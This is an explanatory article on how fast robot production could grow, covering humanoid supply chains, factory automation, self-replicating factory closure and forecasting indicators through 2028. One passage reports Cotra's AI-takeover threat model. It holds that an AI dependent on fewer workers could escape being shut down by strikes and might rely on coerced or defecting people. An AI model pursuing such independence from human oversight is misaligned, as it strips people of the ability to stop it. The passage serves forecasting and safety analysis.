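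Parts are a further obstacle. A billion humanoids a year would need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current output. To deal with this, the conversion in Todd's approach would have to extend far beyond the assembly plants to car suppliers. Some suppliers could probably switch, since they already cut gears and wind motors on an enormous scale.

A reader with manufacturing experience makes a similar objection at the end of Todd's post. The reader argues that assembly plants are rarely the bottleneck, because each depends on several layers of suppliers, often spread across a whole region, and stops when a single part fails to arrive. The reader also thinks that humanoids are more like medical robots or chipmaking equipment than cars, that workers still build such machines by hand, and that going from the lab to mass production would take 20 years.

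The point about suppliers is strong, and xAI's trailers and Tesla's missing magnets both illustrate it. The 20-year figure is less convincing, because the reader has in mind a robot with 240 independent movements. By Harmonic Drive Systems' count, even a humanoid with complex hands needs only about a fifth as many. AgiBot also went from start-up to mass producer in far less than 20 years, though many of its models are small and simple.

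Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defended very fast growth in the *Once robots can do physical jobs* discussion. He thought cars and humanoids had much the same basic components, including batteries, chips, motors and sensors, and needed similar precision. He also thought early robots could be crude, since a factory could use one that had to stay plugged in, worked at half speed and wore out within a year.

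For a world without superintelligence, Kokotajlo compared robots to combat aircraft in the Second World War. From a quick look at the data, he thought aircraft production had grown about tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubled each year. He suggested that robot production might go from 10,000 to a billion a year in five years. That would require tenfold growth every year. Todd noted in reply that the wartime economy did not achieve this. Tenfold growth in each of the first two years, followed by three annual doublings, would raise production from 10,000 robots a year to 8 million. Starting from the present rate of about 64,000 a year, it would reach roughly 50 million. On Kokotajlo's reading of the wartime record, then, people could build a very large robot industry in five years without superintelligence, but one far short of a billion robots a year.

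Kokotajlo expects a superintelligence to go much faster. It might study the records of Tesla, Ford, SpaceX and others, and within a week produce a plan for refitting existing factories to make a million robots a year. Carrying out the plan would take six months. He guesses that output would reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence. He argues that good management can overcome bottlenecks, citing SpaceX, which he says seems to move about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin. He expects a superintelligence to be at least as far ahead of Musk as Musk is of typical competitors.

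Going from 64,000 robots a year to a billion within a year would mean doubling output every 26 days, about six times as fast as the quickest case in the wartime table. The SpaceX comparison offers only limited support for the idea that such rapid growth is possible, because a single well-run company can move fast by hiring the best engineers and buying parts that other firms would have used. When every robot maker, reducer factory and magnet plant has to grow at once, nobody has spare parts to sell. A superintelligence would have to speed up the whole supply chain, including physical steps such as pouring foundations, heat-treating steel and testing new machines.

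AI could help in ways that Denain and Rivière do not count. With better planning, hundreds of suppliers could start building at the same time instead of waiting for orders, which would avoid the kind of delay that Leaderdrive chose. AI might also design robots that need fewer reducers. Robot labour would probably matter later, because people can staff the first factories and few capable robots would be available to help them. Denain and Rivière expect robots to shorten the timetable after the first few waves of production.

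## How much of production still needs people

Robots can speed up factory building only by doing work that people would otherwise have to do. The number of robots doesn't measure how much of that work they have taken over. A plant with thousands of robots may need only a few dozen mechanics, but it will soon stop without them. Two more useful measures are the human hours that go into each unit made and the share of its own machines, parts and repairs that an automated system can supply.

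### Human hours and closure

Human hours per unit should include work by suppliers as well as work in the final factory. Suppose a robot takes 10 hours of human work to assemble, and its parts and materials take another 90. Fully automating assembly would reduce the total only from 100 hours to 90.

Statisticians could calculate the total from input-output tables like the ones Binder used. If l lists the hours that each industry's own workers put in per dollar of output, and v lists the total hours including suppliers, then

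v = l + v(A + D)

As before, A stands for the inputs each industry uses up and D for the replacement of worn-out equipment. The equation adds an industry's own hours to the hours needed to make everything it buys.

Writers on self-replicating machines call the other measure closure. A system with full closure could keep running and growing on only raw materials and energy from outside. *Are self replicating machines feasible* uses a strict definition that requires the factory to make all its components and all the tools needed to make them.

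A factory can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A phone factory might use very little labour per phone, but its closure would be close to zero because phones can't be used to make more phones.

### NASA's factory on the Moon

NASA examined closure in detail in a 1980 summer study. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the resulting design for a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and make another 100 tons of its own components each year from lunar soil. The idea was attractive because self-replicating factories could grow exponentially. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports an earlier NASA group's calculation that an ordinary 100-ton factory would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, while a self-replicating one would need less than 20.

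The 1980 study distinguished closure of matter, energy and information, which required the factory to make its own parts, generate its own power and control its own work. If people on Earth steered the robots, the factory could still copy itself physically, but it would lack information closure.

To design such a factory, engineers would look for parts it couldn't make and add machines to make them. Those machines would contain new parts, which might require still more machines. If each part requires m further new parts on average, the full list is 1 + m + m² + …, or 1/(1 − m), times as long as the original. At m = 0.5 the list doubles, and at m = 0.9 it grows tenfold. If m is 1 or more, the list never ends. The study expressed confidence that the list would end, since the world's existing machines, with people running them, already make one another. It left open how small a self-sufficient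 set of machines could be.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90 to 96 per cent closure was attainable. Engineers called the remainder "vitamin parts", which were mostly light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Measuring closure by weight can therefore be misleading, because a robot industry could make 95 per cent of its own weight and still depend completely on people for its chips.

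The last few per cent of closure also required processing by far the most lunar soil. A factory using the same mix of materials as American industry could get above 90 per cent closure by processing at most 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, but full closure took almost 3,000 kilograms. The increase came from elements that are rare on the Moon, so it is weak evidence about how hard the last human jobs on Earth would be to automate.

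In the study, a factory designed around only 18 elements needed just 45 kilograms of soil for full closure. A 2024 conference paper, *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines*, takes the same approach. It starts from a list of materials available on the Moon and proposes 3D-printing the machine's major components from them. An automated economy on Earth could likewise redesign its machines to avoid parts that only people can make.

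### Factories that run in the dark

Engineers call a factory that can run with nobody on the floor a "lights-out" or "dark" factory. The best-known examples belong to FANUC, the Japanese robot maker. Industrial Automation India reports that several of FANUC's production lines can run by themselves for weeks, with robots assembling robots. People still design, program and supervise the systems and do preventive maintenance.

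According to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, its machining plants can run unmanned for long periods, including nights and weekends. Robots also do every step in making servo amplifiers, the units that drive motors, from mounting the circuit boards to testing. But people still work alongside robots to assemble spindles for machine tools and the heavy parts of moulding machines. In the plant that makes robots, FANUC describes the transport and testing of finished robots as automatic, but does not say that their assembly is.

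Of the companies discussed here, FANUC probably comes closest to making everything its own production needs. Its moulding machines make plastic parts for its motors and controllers, and its robots help machine parts for more robots. But its list of plants includes none that make chips, magnets or raw metal.

FANUC also still hires people when it expands. In March 2026 it announced a $90 million, 840,000-square-foot site in Michigan (FANUC, 2026). The site will add about 225 jobs, according to Plant's *Fanuc America Announces Us$90M Investment To Expand U.S. Robot Manufacturing Capacity* (2026). That is one job per 3,700 square feet, compared with one per 140 in Agility's plans for RoboFab. The comparison exaggerates how few workers FANUC needs for its floor space, because part of the site will be a distribution centre and part is space for possible later expansion.

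Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing opened in 2024 and can make 10 million phones a year. Its chief executive, Lei Jun, said that "100% of the key processes are automated" (New Atlas, 2024). The figure for the whole production line is 81 per cent, according to SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone*, and people still supervise and maintain it. Both percentages could be right if Xiaomi doesn't count the manual steps as key. If every step took the same amount of human time before automation, automating 81 per cent of them would cut labour on the line to about a fifth of its former level, plus the time new technicians spend on the machines.

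Some of those technicians are former phone assemblers, whom Xiaomi began retraining in 2024 to look after robots, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *The Tech Enabling China's 'Dark Factories'*. A headcount would show how much labour the plant saves, but companies have reasons not to publicise it. All About Industries says that Xiaomi's publicity department now talks less about its "dark factory" because many people still consider factories with very few employees taboo.

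Two Chinese sites that Xinhua visited in 2026 matter more for an industrial explosion, because they supply things new factories need. At a machine-tool maker in Shenyang, driverless carts bring large workpieces to more than ten machining centres, and robot arms load them, day and night. Previously, each worker looked after one or two machines and loaded them by hand. A manager said the automated line had raised productivity by 50 per cent. If that means output per worker, human hours per part fell by only a third, much less than one would expect from a nearly empty workshop.

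The other site is an ore-processing plant owned by the steelmaker Ansteel. Robots inspect and clean it. The plant still needs operators, but they now run the whole process from a control room two kilometres away, out of danger.

Automation depends on suppliers in other countries as well as other industries. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes a possible future in which Chinese robots work by themselves in dark factories but still contain some components from Germany and Japan.

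### Robots that build robots

Robots can be said to "build robots" even when they do very little of the work. The NASA team imagined a robot that reproduced by putting a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot. A robot's contribution depends on how finished the parts are when it receives them.

The team's development plan therefore had three stages, as Freitas and Merkle explain:

1. Robot arms put together a computer and another set of arms from ready-made modules.
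2. They assemble the modules from individual motors, bearings and chips.
3. They build the machines that make those parts.

NASA never funded the plan. Humanoid makers today have yet to show that their robots can complete even the first stage without people.

The most prominent claim comes from UBTECH, which in September 2026 began production at a plant in Liuzhou designed to make 10,000 humanoids a year. *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that robots there assist with manufacturing, testing and storage, and that Siemens-built software manages production. "Assist" could mean anything from carrying boxes to fitting joints.

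The plant's planned output of 10,000 robots a year suggests that people still play a large part. TechRadar's *UBTech reveals world-first robot factory* gives the plant's speed as one robot every ten minutes. At that speed, 10,000 robots would take about 1,700 hours, roughly one day shift every weekday for a year. A plant that needed no people could run day and night all year and make more than 50,000. UBTECH may also have planned for fewer hours because it expects a shortage of orders or parts.

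Elsewhere, people do much of the assembly. Photographs in Associated Press' *China can build humanoids at scale* (2026), taken on a media tour in May 2026, show workers putting together robot legs at LY iTech's robot factory in Beijing. Figure said in 2025 that it planned to use its own humanoids on the line that makes them. Tesla is converting part of its car-making site in Fremont, California, to produce Optimus, and expects to ship the robot in 2027, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Tesla's plan to make robots there does not mean that robots will run the factory.

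Robots in real use so far do small parts of production work. Almond's Axol robot smooths spacers for other Axols. SlashGear reports that the battery maker CATL has begun to use humanoids on its production lines, and robots also need batteries.

Ordinary robot arms have helped make other arms at FANUC for years, yet world output of arms has been doubling only about every eight years. Robots that build robots therefore don't produce explosive growth when people still do the remaining work and demand is limited. Humanoids would have to take over that work, including repairs, which consist largely of departures from routine. But they are least capable when something unexpected happens. Industry executives say in *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) that the machines still struggle with tasks that require intuition or a departure from programmed routines.

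### AI as planner and supervisor

AI has made more progress with the office work of running a factory. Xiaomi's software schedules production, looks for defects, directs the movement of parts and warns of maintenance problems. In Chongqing, two companies sell AI systems that learn from repair requests and maintenance logs. The systems identify the likely cause of a fault and suggest what to do next, as iChongqing reports, but a technician still makes the repair.

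Broad statistics about AI in factories are weak evidence of how much production still needs people. Xinhua reports that more than 30 per cent of China's larger manufacturers use AI. The Shenyang plant uses it, among other things, to spot open flames and people smoking, which is helpful but doesn't reduce the work of making machine tools.

People reportedly still do four jobs at FANUC: design, programming, supervision and maintenance. The first three are mostly thinking work, so an AI that could do all thinking work would take them over and leave maintenance as the main job that needs people on site. Human hours per unit could then fall considerably without better robots. The factory would still need mechanics to keep running, although an AI might direct them, as in the first stage of the industrial explosion that Forethought describes.

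### Can output grow twentyfold with people still in the loop?

If people are needed for a share h of the work, the same workforce can support 1/h times as much output once it has moved to that work. This gives Binder's figure of twentyfold growth for an economy in which people still do one task in 20, and hundredfold growth if they are needed for only one in 100. An economy doubling every year would reach the twentyfold limit in 4.3 years and the hundredfold limit in 6.6 years.

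After that, output could keep doubling every year only if human hours per unit halved every year. Binder expects people will probably have found ways to automate the last tasks by then. This is a guess about technology and doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

The calculation also assumes that everyone whose job disappears can and will do one of the remaining jobs. If only a fraction f of them do, then for every 100 workers, 95f join the 5 who already do the remaining work, so output can grow by a factor of (5 + 95f) ÷ 5, or 1 + 19f.

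| Share of displaced workers who move | Growth before workers run short | Time at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20-fold | 4.3 years |
| Half | 10.5-fold | 3.4 years |
| A quarter | 5.8-fold | 2.5 years |
| One in ten | 2.9-fold | 1.5 years |
| None | None | – |

Binder's argument holds up fairly well even if many people can't or won't move. If only a quarter of displaced workers moved, output could still grow almost sixfold. AI coaching through a camera and an earpiece would also help, because workers could start new jobs with less training. But these are averages, and a single essential job that takes ten years to learn could delay everything else.

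Lee objects that some jobs will still need a person on site. In Cotra and Lee, he lists mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables, and crawling under buildings to connect them. A robot may do 99 per cent of such a job, but somebody has to be there for the rest. If the economy needs a resource from a mine in Chile, that person has to be at the mine.

If a mine has 20 workers on each shift and robots take over 99 per cent of the work, the remaining work would take a fifth of one person's time. The mine would still need one person on every shift, so its workforce would fall to a twentieth of its former size, not a hundredth. At a site with two workers per shift, the workforce would fall by only half. A country with many small sites would therefore need far more people than the remaining hours of work alone would require.

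This makes it much harder to reduce the number of workers to zero, but it limits growth less. If every mine went from 20 workers per shift to one, the same workforce could staff 20 times as many mines, provided people were willing to live near them. Larger mines would need even fewer people per tonne of ore. Remote control could reduce the problem further. Ansteel's operators sit two kilometres from their mills. If robots could make repairs on site, a specialist in one city could help at mines on several continents.

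Binder and Lee are largely answering different questions. Binder asks whether output could grow very fast, and Lee asks whether AI could do without people. Both could be right, because the world's factories could multiply twentyfold and still need millions of people to keep them running.

Lee and Cotra disagree mainly about how long the last tasks would take to automate. Lee expects companies to keep using specialised machines for 95 to 99 per cent of a job and hire a person for the rest. This could leave people doing a small part of thousands of different jobs, with each part too small to justify a new machine. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn these remaining tasks together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

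### A map of the people AI depends on

In the debate with Lee, Cotra proposed measuring how far AI is from doing without people by mapping in detail everything that goes into producing it, including chip factories and power generation. The map would show which tasks people do and which ones machines do, and how many people could die today "without affecting the AIs". Researchers would track that number over time. Cotra guesses that AI currently needs tens of millions of people. Nobody seems to have made such a map yet.

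It is hard to decide where the map should end because, as Collier pointed out in the debate, chips and energy are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. Chip factories need chemicals, the chemical plants need pumps, and all the workers need food. For a first estimate of the human hours needed, researchers could use input-output tables and multiply what AI companies spend in each industry by the total human hours per dollar, v. American tables alone would not be enough, because many of the chip factories and mines are abroad.

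Labor hours would also have to be sorted by skill. An AI could probably find another person to follow instructions through an earpiece, but it would have more trouble replacing one of the few engineers who know how to fix a particular machine in a Taiwanese chip factory. Lee thinks most routine work in those factories is probably automated already, and that people are there largely to deal with breakdowns.

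Cotra thinks it really matters for AI takeover whether production still needs a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because people can refuse to work. An AI that depended on tens of millions of people would need a functioning society, and many of those people could shut it down by stopping work. If it needed only a few thousand, it might manage with coerced workers or volunteers who had changed sides.

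She finds it plausible that millions of robots could sustain a sizeable AI population with only thousands of people doing the work the robots can't. Lee disagrees, and thinks it would take tens of millions of people. He thinks an AI could run a society by directing people who wear cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he hopes people would not tolerate this.

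Going from 30 million people to 3,000 means halving the number about 13 times. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. To fall that far in that time, the number of people would have to halve every nine months, even if the AI population stayed the same size.

Past automation has been far slower. China had about 115 million manufacturing workers in 2013 but fewer than 85 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in Open Magazine's *Inside China's dark factories*. If output doubled over those 12 years, the number of workers per unit of output halved about every eight years, and some of that fall probably came from changes in what China makes. Cotra's forecast therefore requires human labour per unit of output to fall about ten times as fast as it did in China, which was automating quickly. She expects general-purpose robots and much more capable AI to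 make this possible.

In her January post, Cotra also expects a period before AI becomes self-sufficient when nobody is sure how irreplaceable people are. AI would do most research and development and robots would be common, but people would still do scattered tasks. Owners could reduce the uncertainty by measuring how long each plant, mine and power station can run before someone has to go in. FANUC's best lines reportedly run for weeks, but a chain of factories can run only until one of them fails and the stocks of its output run out.

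## Which figures through 2028 would favour each view

Near the end of Cotra and Lee, Collier asks what they would expect to see in the next two or three years if self-sufficient AI were about ten years away. Lee would watch how many humanoids companies make, what the robots can do and, above all, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. Cotra would plot how robot hands improve and how fast factories make humanoids. She also expects general-purpose robots to get better at handling changes around them. If those robots made no progress, she would push back her forecast for AI that sustains itself with robots.

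Lee and Cotra largely agree on this list. A rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would convince Lee that he was wrong, even if the robots were mediocre. Cotra adds the share of work in chip factories and power stations that machines do, which should grow over the next few years if she is right.

Lee and Cotra disagree about which robots matter. Lee calls humanoids "a canary in the coal mine". If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential for carrying parts to specialised machines and repairing those machines. If humanoids could do more and more jobs, he could imagine them doing every job after a decade or so. Cotra accepts that the last few tasks might require humanoids, but she would count automation by any kind of machine.

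Cotra's test is better for judging the fast view, because output could double every year with fixed arms, driverless lorries and some human helpers. Lee's is better for judging whether AI could do without people. But Lee mainly wants to know whether one robot can take over many different jobs, and such a robot might not look human. Lichtenberg reports that the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicts successful robots will have wheels. If Brooks is right, humanoid sales could stay low while wheeled robots with arms did the work that Lee expects people to keep.

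Cotra also asked Lee whether they should extrapolate, as people do with solar panels, if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once such a trend has started. He did not think durability improves as predictably, so rapid production growth would not be enough for him without repair records.

None of these figures would say much about Cotra's other route to self-sufficient AI, in which a superintelligence invents tiny self-replicating machines.

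### Forecasts of robot production

TechNode published a forecast of humanoid shipments alongside Smart Analytics Global's count for the first half of 2026. TechNode does not name the forecaster, but it is probably Smart Analytics Global. Lichtenberg gives Bank of America's forecast, and Yicai's *集邦咨询：预估2027年全球人形机器人出货量上看15万台* (2026) gives one from the market research firm TrendForce.

| Forecaster | 2026 | 2027 | 2030 | Doubling time of yearly output |
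|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 60,000 | – | 500,000 | 16 months |
| Bank of America | 90,000 | – | 1.2 million | 13 months |
| TrendForce | – | Up to 150,000 | – | – |
| Denain and Rivière | – | Yearly rate of 200,000 by December | Depends on demand | 9 months in late 2027 |

Bank of America's figure of about 90,000 humanoids for 2026 is almost certainly too high. By Counterpoint's count, makers shipped about 38,000 in the first nine months. To reach Bank of America's figure, they would have to ship 52,000 in the last three, more than three times as many as in the third quarter. They could still ship 60,000 over the full year.

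The two forecasts for 2027 are closer than they look, because Denain and Rivière give the annual rate of production at the end of the year, whereas TrendForce gives the total for the whole year. If output doubles every nine months and reaches a yearly rate of 200,000 in December, the year's total is about 130,000. Denain and Rivière also extended the 2022–2025 trend to 2031 and got 75 million humanoids a year, but they consider this much more speculative than the same extrapolation for other robots.

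The IFR forecasts 655,000 industrial robot installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which implies growth of about 7 per cent a year and about 750,000 installations in 2028. According to Xinhua, it expects growth of 5 to 10 per cent a year in China. One would expect numbers like these if AI made little difference to factory robots before 2030.

Most of these forecasters have some interest in the result. Market research firms sell reports to robot makers and their investors, and banks can earn fees when robot companies raise money. IFR represents the robot industry, so its modest forecast is more believable. Brooks co-founded iRobot, which made its name with wheeled vacuum cleaners. Neither Epoch AI, which published Denain and Rivière's forecast, nor the *AI 2027* team sells robots, though the *AI 2027* team members' reputations depend partly on whether fast forecasts come true.

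Forecasters on the website Metaculus earn points for accuracy and have no obvious commercial interest, but few of them have answered the robotics questions. Epoch AI prepared a series of these questions with Metaculus to accompany Denain and Rivière's report. The questions appear on the profile of a forecaster called exmateriae, whom Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* identifies as Yann Rivière. The series therefore isn't fully independent of the report, although other people supply most of the forecasts.

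In early December 2026, 31 forecasters gave an 80 per cent chance that some organisation or state would launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. The sum is more than 100 times what investors put into humanoid companies in 2025. The estimate had moved by nine percentage points in a week, and it covers only the launch of a project, which is much easier than spending the money.

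Forecasters expect slower progress in what robots can do. Sixteen forecasters expect general-purpose robots to be able to build a small house unaided in August 2032. On Metaculus' question *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, 19 forecasters give August 2030. A commercial robot that could build a computer unaided by the end of 2028 would therefore be well ahead of that forecast.

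In mid-2026, a larger group of 112 forecasters gave a 74 per cent chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. The figure was 45 per cent in late 2025. Several humanoids already cost less than $20,000, so the result will depend mostly on what counts as learning a task.

Other Metaculus questions are less useful for choosing between the views. Metaculus (2024) asks whether Tesla will "mass produce" humanoids by the end of 2027, but sets the threshold at only 1,000 identical robots. In late 2025, 23 people answering Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) estimated 3.47 million household humanoids before 2031. That estimate deserves little weight. Even Bank of America's forecast, the highest in the table for 2030, implies only about 2.4 million humanoids of all kinds from 2026 to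 2030.

### What a million robots a month would take

In *AI 2027*, the special economic zones make a million robots a month by December 2028. How far this is from present production depends on what counts as a robot. Factories already make about four million drones and wheeled robots a month, and most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. The scenario's figure must refer to robots that can help build factories and more robots.

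If that means humanoids, makers would have to go from shipping about 3,700 a month, as they did in the first half of 2026, to a million a month by December 2028. Output would have to double about eight times in 32 months, or once every four months. If it kept doubling every eight months, as it has most recently, it would reach only about 60,000 a month by then.

In the scenario, production surges only after superintelligence arrives in December 2027, so the fast view can be right even if humanoid output in 2027 only follows the existing trend. If makers are by then producing humanoids at the rate Denain and Rivière expect, about 17,000 a month, output would have to rise sixtyfold in a year to match the scenario, doubling every two months. Synthetic rubber, the fastest-growing of the wartime industries, took five months to double.

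Converted car factories could provide enough floor space to build 12 million humanoids a year. At Denain and Rivière's estimate of robots per square foot, this would take up about a seventh of the world's car assembly plants. Parts would be harder to supply, because output of planetary reducers would have to rise 24-fold. Denain and Rivière think that increase is possible after a demand shock, but only by 2030.

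If all industrial robots count, the starting point is much higher. Factories installed about 50,000 a month in 2025, so output would have to rise twentyfold, doubling every nine or ten months from then on, or every seven months if IFR's forecast for 2026 is right. At 2025's growth rate of 11 per cent, a twentyfold rise would take almost 29 years.

Large-scale conversion of car plants to robot production would be visible before the robots appeared. Converting a plant takes 6 to 10 months, so many plants would have to stop making cars between about February and June 2028 to make robots by December. Reducer makers would need to order machine tools at least as early.

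If robot production hasn't reached a million a month by the end of December 2028, that will not by itself refute the fast view. *AI 2027* explains that 2027 was the single most likely year for superhuman AI at the time of publication, and that the median forecasts were somewhat later. A fairer version of the prediction is that production will reach a million robots a month within about a year of superintelligence, whenever it arrives.

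### Eight indicators

The following table lists figures that people could check for 2028. The thresholds are this reference's own, and neither side has agreed to them.

| Indicator | Latest value | Favours the fast view | Favours the slow view | Settles little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed per year | 600,000 in 2025 | Over 1.2 million | Under 800,000 | 900,000, with most of the rise in China |
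| Humanoids made per year | About 54,000 in 2026, if the fourth quarter matches the third | Over 1 million | Under 150,000 | 170,000 to 330,000 |
| Share of new humanoids in paid production work | At most 18% in early 2026 | Over 50%, with repeat orders | Under 25% | 70% go to factories, mostly for trials |
| Success at unfamiliar tasks in unfamiliar places | 60–80% on short tasks | Over 99% without new demonstrations | Under 90% | 99% on tasks the robot trained for |
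| Human interventions per robot-hour | No published rate; perhaps 2.4 for Digit | Under 0.1 at several customers' sites | Over 1 | A low rate that leaves out remote operators |
| Planetary reducers made per year | About 3 million | Over 12 million | Under 6 million | Large announced capacity |
| Time to build a robot factory | 10–12 months in China, 2 years or more in the West | Under 6 months in China and under a year in the West, at many sites | No change | One showpiece factory opens early |
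| Human hours per humanoid | About 100 planned at RoboFab, without suppliers | Total, with suppliers, halves in 2 years | Total falls by less than 20% in 2 years | Assembly needs fewer people but suppliers hire more |

The threshold of 800,000 industrial robots is slightly above the roughly 750,000 that IFR's forecast implies for 2028. Fewer than 800,000 would mean that AI had not noticeably changed the trend. If the forecast held through 2027 and output then doubled in a year, factories would install about 1.4 million robots in 2028. The fast view's threshold is somewhat lower than that because new production lines would take part of the year to open. IFR counts humanoids separately, so this indicator could miss growth that had shifted to them.

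Smart Analytics Global's forecast implies about 170,000 humanoids in 2028, and Bank of America's implies about 330,000. People on both sides could expect a result in that range. Lee's own timetable allows for output to double every year, and two doublings from 54,000 would give 216,000. A million would be three times the higher forecast. A result under 150,000 would mean that growth had slowed sharply while the industry was still small.

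Lichtenberg reports that Counterpoint expects warehousing, car making and other manufacturing to account for 72 per cent of humanoid installations by 2027. Counterpoint counted only 18 per cent of shipments going to factories and warehouses in early 2026. Even a rise to 72 per cent would be weak evidence unless the robots were doing paid work, so repeat orders are also a criterion in the table.

The thresholds for unfamiliar tasks reflect how errors accumulate over the steps of a job. A robot that can't correct its mistakes would finish a ten-step job about 90 per cent of the time at the higher threshold, but only a third of the time at the lower one. Repeating Epoch AI's early-2026 assessment every year on the same 14 tasks would be a good start, provided the testers also moved the robots to new buildings.

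The intervention rate for Digit is a rough estimate. If each intervention takes two minutes, a robot that needs one an hour uses about 3 per cent of a person's time, so the workforce could support roughly 30 times as much output. At one intervention every ten hours, it could support roughly 300 times as much. A robot that needed several interventions an hour could still be profitable, but a shortage of supervisors would limit output much sooner.

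If reducer output less than doubles by 2028, it will have grown more slowly than Denain and Rivière expect even without a demand shock. A fourfold rise by then would be two years ahead of their forecast. Estimates of total reducer output are unreliable, so the growth of a few large suppliers may be a better measure.

Denain and Rivière's lower estimate for building a robot factory in China, if money were not a constraint, is six months. If companies built many factories there faster than that, it would suggest that better planning, and not only more money, had shortened construction. For Western companies, building at close to China's present speed would suggest the same.

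RoboFab's plan for 500 workers to build 10,000 robots a year implies about 100 human hours per robot. Denain and Rivière's figures for very large factories imply 8 to 24 hours, so much of any fall from 100 hours could come from ordinary economies of scale. Comparing factories of similar size would help to separate the effect of AI. The slow view's threshold is based on China, where workers per unit of manufacturing output fell by about 16 per cent every two years.

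### How much a result should change a reader's mind

Most of these results are stronger evidence if AI can already do expert remote work, because the fast view predicts rapid growth only after that. Suppose AI reaches this level by early 2027 and fewer than 800,000 industrial robots are installed in 2028. If installations that low are 40 per cent likely on the fast view and 90 per cent likely on the slow view, a reader who began at even odds would now give the fast view a probability of 31 per cent (0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.9)). The table below uses illustrative probabilities to show how the answer changes with the circumstances.

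| When AI can do expert remote work | Chance of slow growth on the fast view | Chance on the slow view | Fast view after slow growth | Fast view after faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By early 2027 | 40% | 90% | 31% | 86% |
| Late 2027 | 70% | 90% | 44% | 75% |
| Not by the end of 2028 | 85% | 90% | 49% | 60% |

The last column covers any result of 800,000 or more. Faster growth changes the odds more than slow growth does, because slow growth is likely on the slow view in every case. Even without capable AI, faster growth would support the fast view a little, since it would suggest that hardware and factories can expand more easily than opponents of that view think.

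In the middle row, slow growth is weaker evidence because factories would have had barely a year to respond. The date when AI became capable enough therefore matters a great deal, and people may disagree about it afterwards. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns that when forecasters expect powerful AI within a few years, changing its definition can double or triple their median estimate of the time until it arrives. She considers AI research fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25 per cent. No company is likely to try this, but writing down a similar standard for other remote jobs in advance would prevent some of the disagreement.

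Several slow results together are weaker evidence than they look, because some of them tend to occur together. Treating low reducer output as independent evidence, as strong as low robot installations, would cut the probability of the fast view from 31 to about 16 per cent. But robot makers buy most precision reducers, so when robot output is low, reducer output will probably be low too. If low reducer output were 90 per cent likely on the fast view and 95 per cent likely on the slow view, given low robot output, it would cut the probability of the fast view only from 31 to 30 per cent. Interventions per hour and success at unfamiliar tasks overlap in a similar way. A result about robot skill adds more to a result about factory construction, because the two can easily move in different directions.

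No result by 2028 could confirm the strongest form of the slow view. Brooks argues that a technology takes decades, "essentially a human lifetime", to spread widely enough to reshape the world economy. Two years of slow growth after capable AI arrives would fit that claim, but would also fit an industrial explosion that began in 2031.

### Results that could mislead

Subsidised sales could make the fast view look stronger than it is, for instance if Chinese state companies bought 300,000 humanoids in 2028. Orders from private companies outside China would be better evidence that the robots were useful, especially if those companies had already used them for a year.

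Stockpiling could cause a similar error for parts. China's suspension of its wider rare-earth controls lasts only until 10 January 2027, so motor makers have a reason to buy extra magnets before then. Suppose, for example, that robot makers use 3 million reducers a year and raise their stocks from one month's supply to five. They would buy an extra million that year, increasing reducer sales by a third with no increase in robot production. Sales would then fall by a quarter the next year. Comparing reducer sales with the number of robots built would reveal the stockpiling.

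A slump in funding could make the slow view look stronger, because robot makers that still lose money would have to cut production even if their technology was improving. Investment is also a poor guide to how well robots work. State of AI says its forecast for humanoids was right about the product but wrong about investment. It cites investment of roughly $3 billion in 2025, up from $1.4 billion in 2024, while Bank of America's estimate for 2025 is $4.3 billion. State of AI now tracks contract renewals, how much customers use the robots, and how often people have to step in or make repairs. These would also be the best figures to check during a slump.

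Regulation is harder to classify. If governments agreed to pause AI or stopped companies from building robot factories, slow growth would be weak evidence about how fast industry could expand. But the slow view predicts delays from ordinary permits, safety rules and trade restrictions, so it would gain support if these still delayed factories after AI became capable. The American ban on new foreign humanoids could reduce sales in the United States for years without affecting production in China, so the world total is more informative than the American one.

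Impressive performances are another poor guide. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, describes Unitree's humanoids performing martial arts at China's televised Spring Festival Gala in February 2026. Robots that can perform a rehearsed routine on a flat stage may still be unable to pick up an unfamiliar tool.

### When the figures will be available

IFR published its figures for 2025 on 24 September 2026, so its figures for 2028 should appear in autumn 2029. At the end of 2028, the latest industrial robot figures will be for 2027, which may be too early for AI to have had much effect.

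Research firms published their counts of humanoid robots for the first half of 2026 in August and September, so their estimates for all of 2028 should be available in early 2029. Leaderdrive and other listed suppliers report their sales at least twice a year.

The hours of human labour needed to make a robot will take longest to measure if researchers rely on official statistics. Binder's 2026 calculations, for example, used detailed American tables for 2017. To measure the labour that went into a robot made in 2028 without a similar delay, researchers would need staffing and production figures from robot makers and their main suppliers, and most companies do not publish them.
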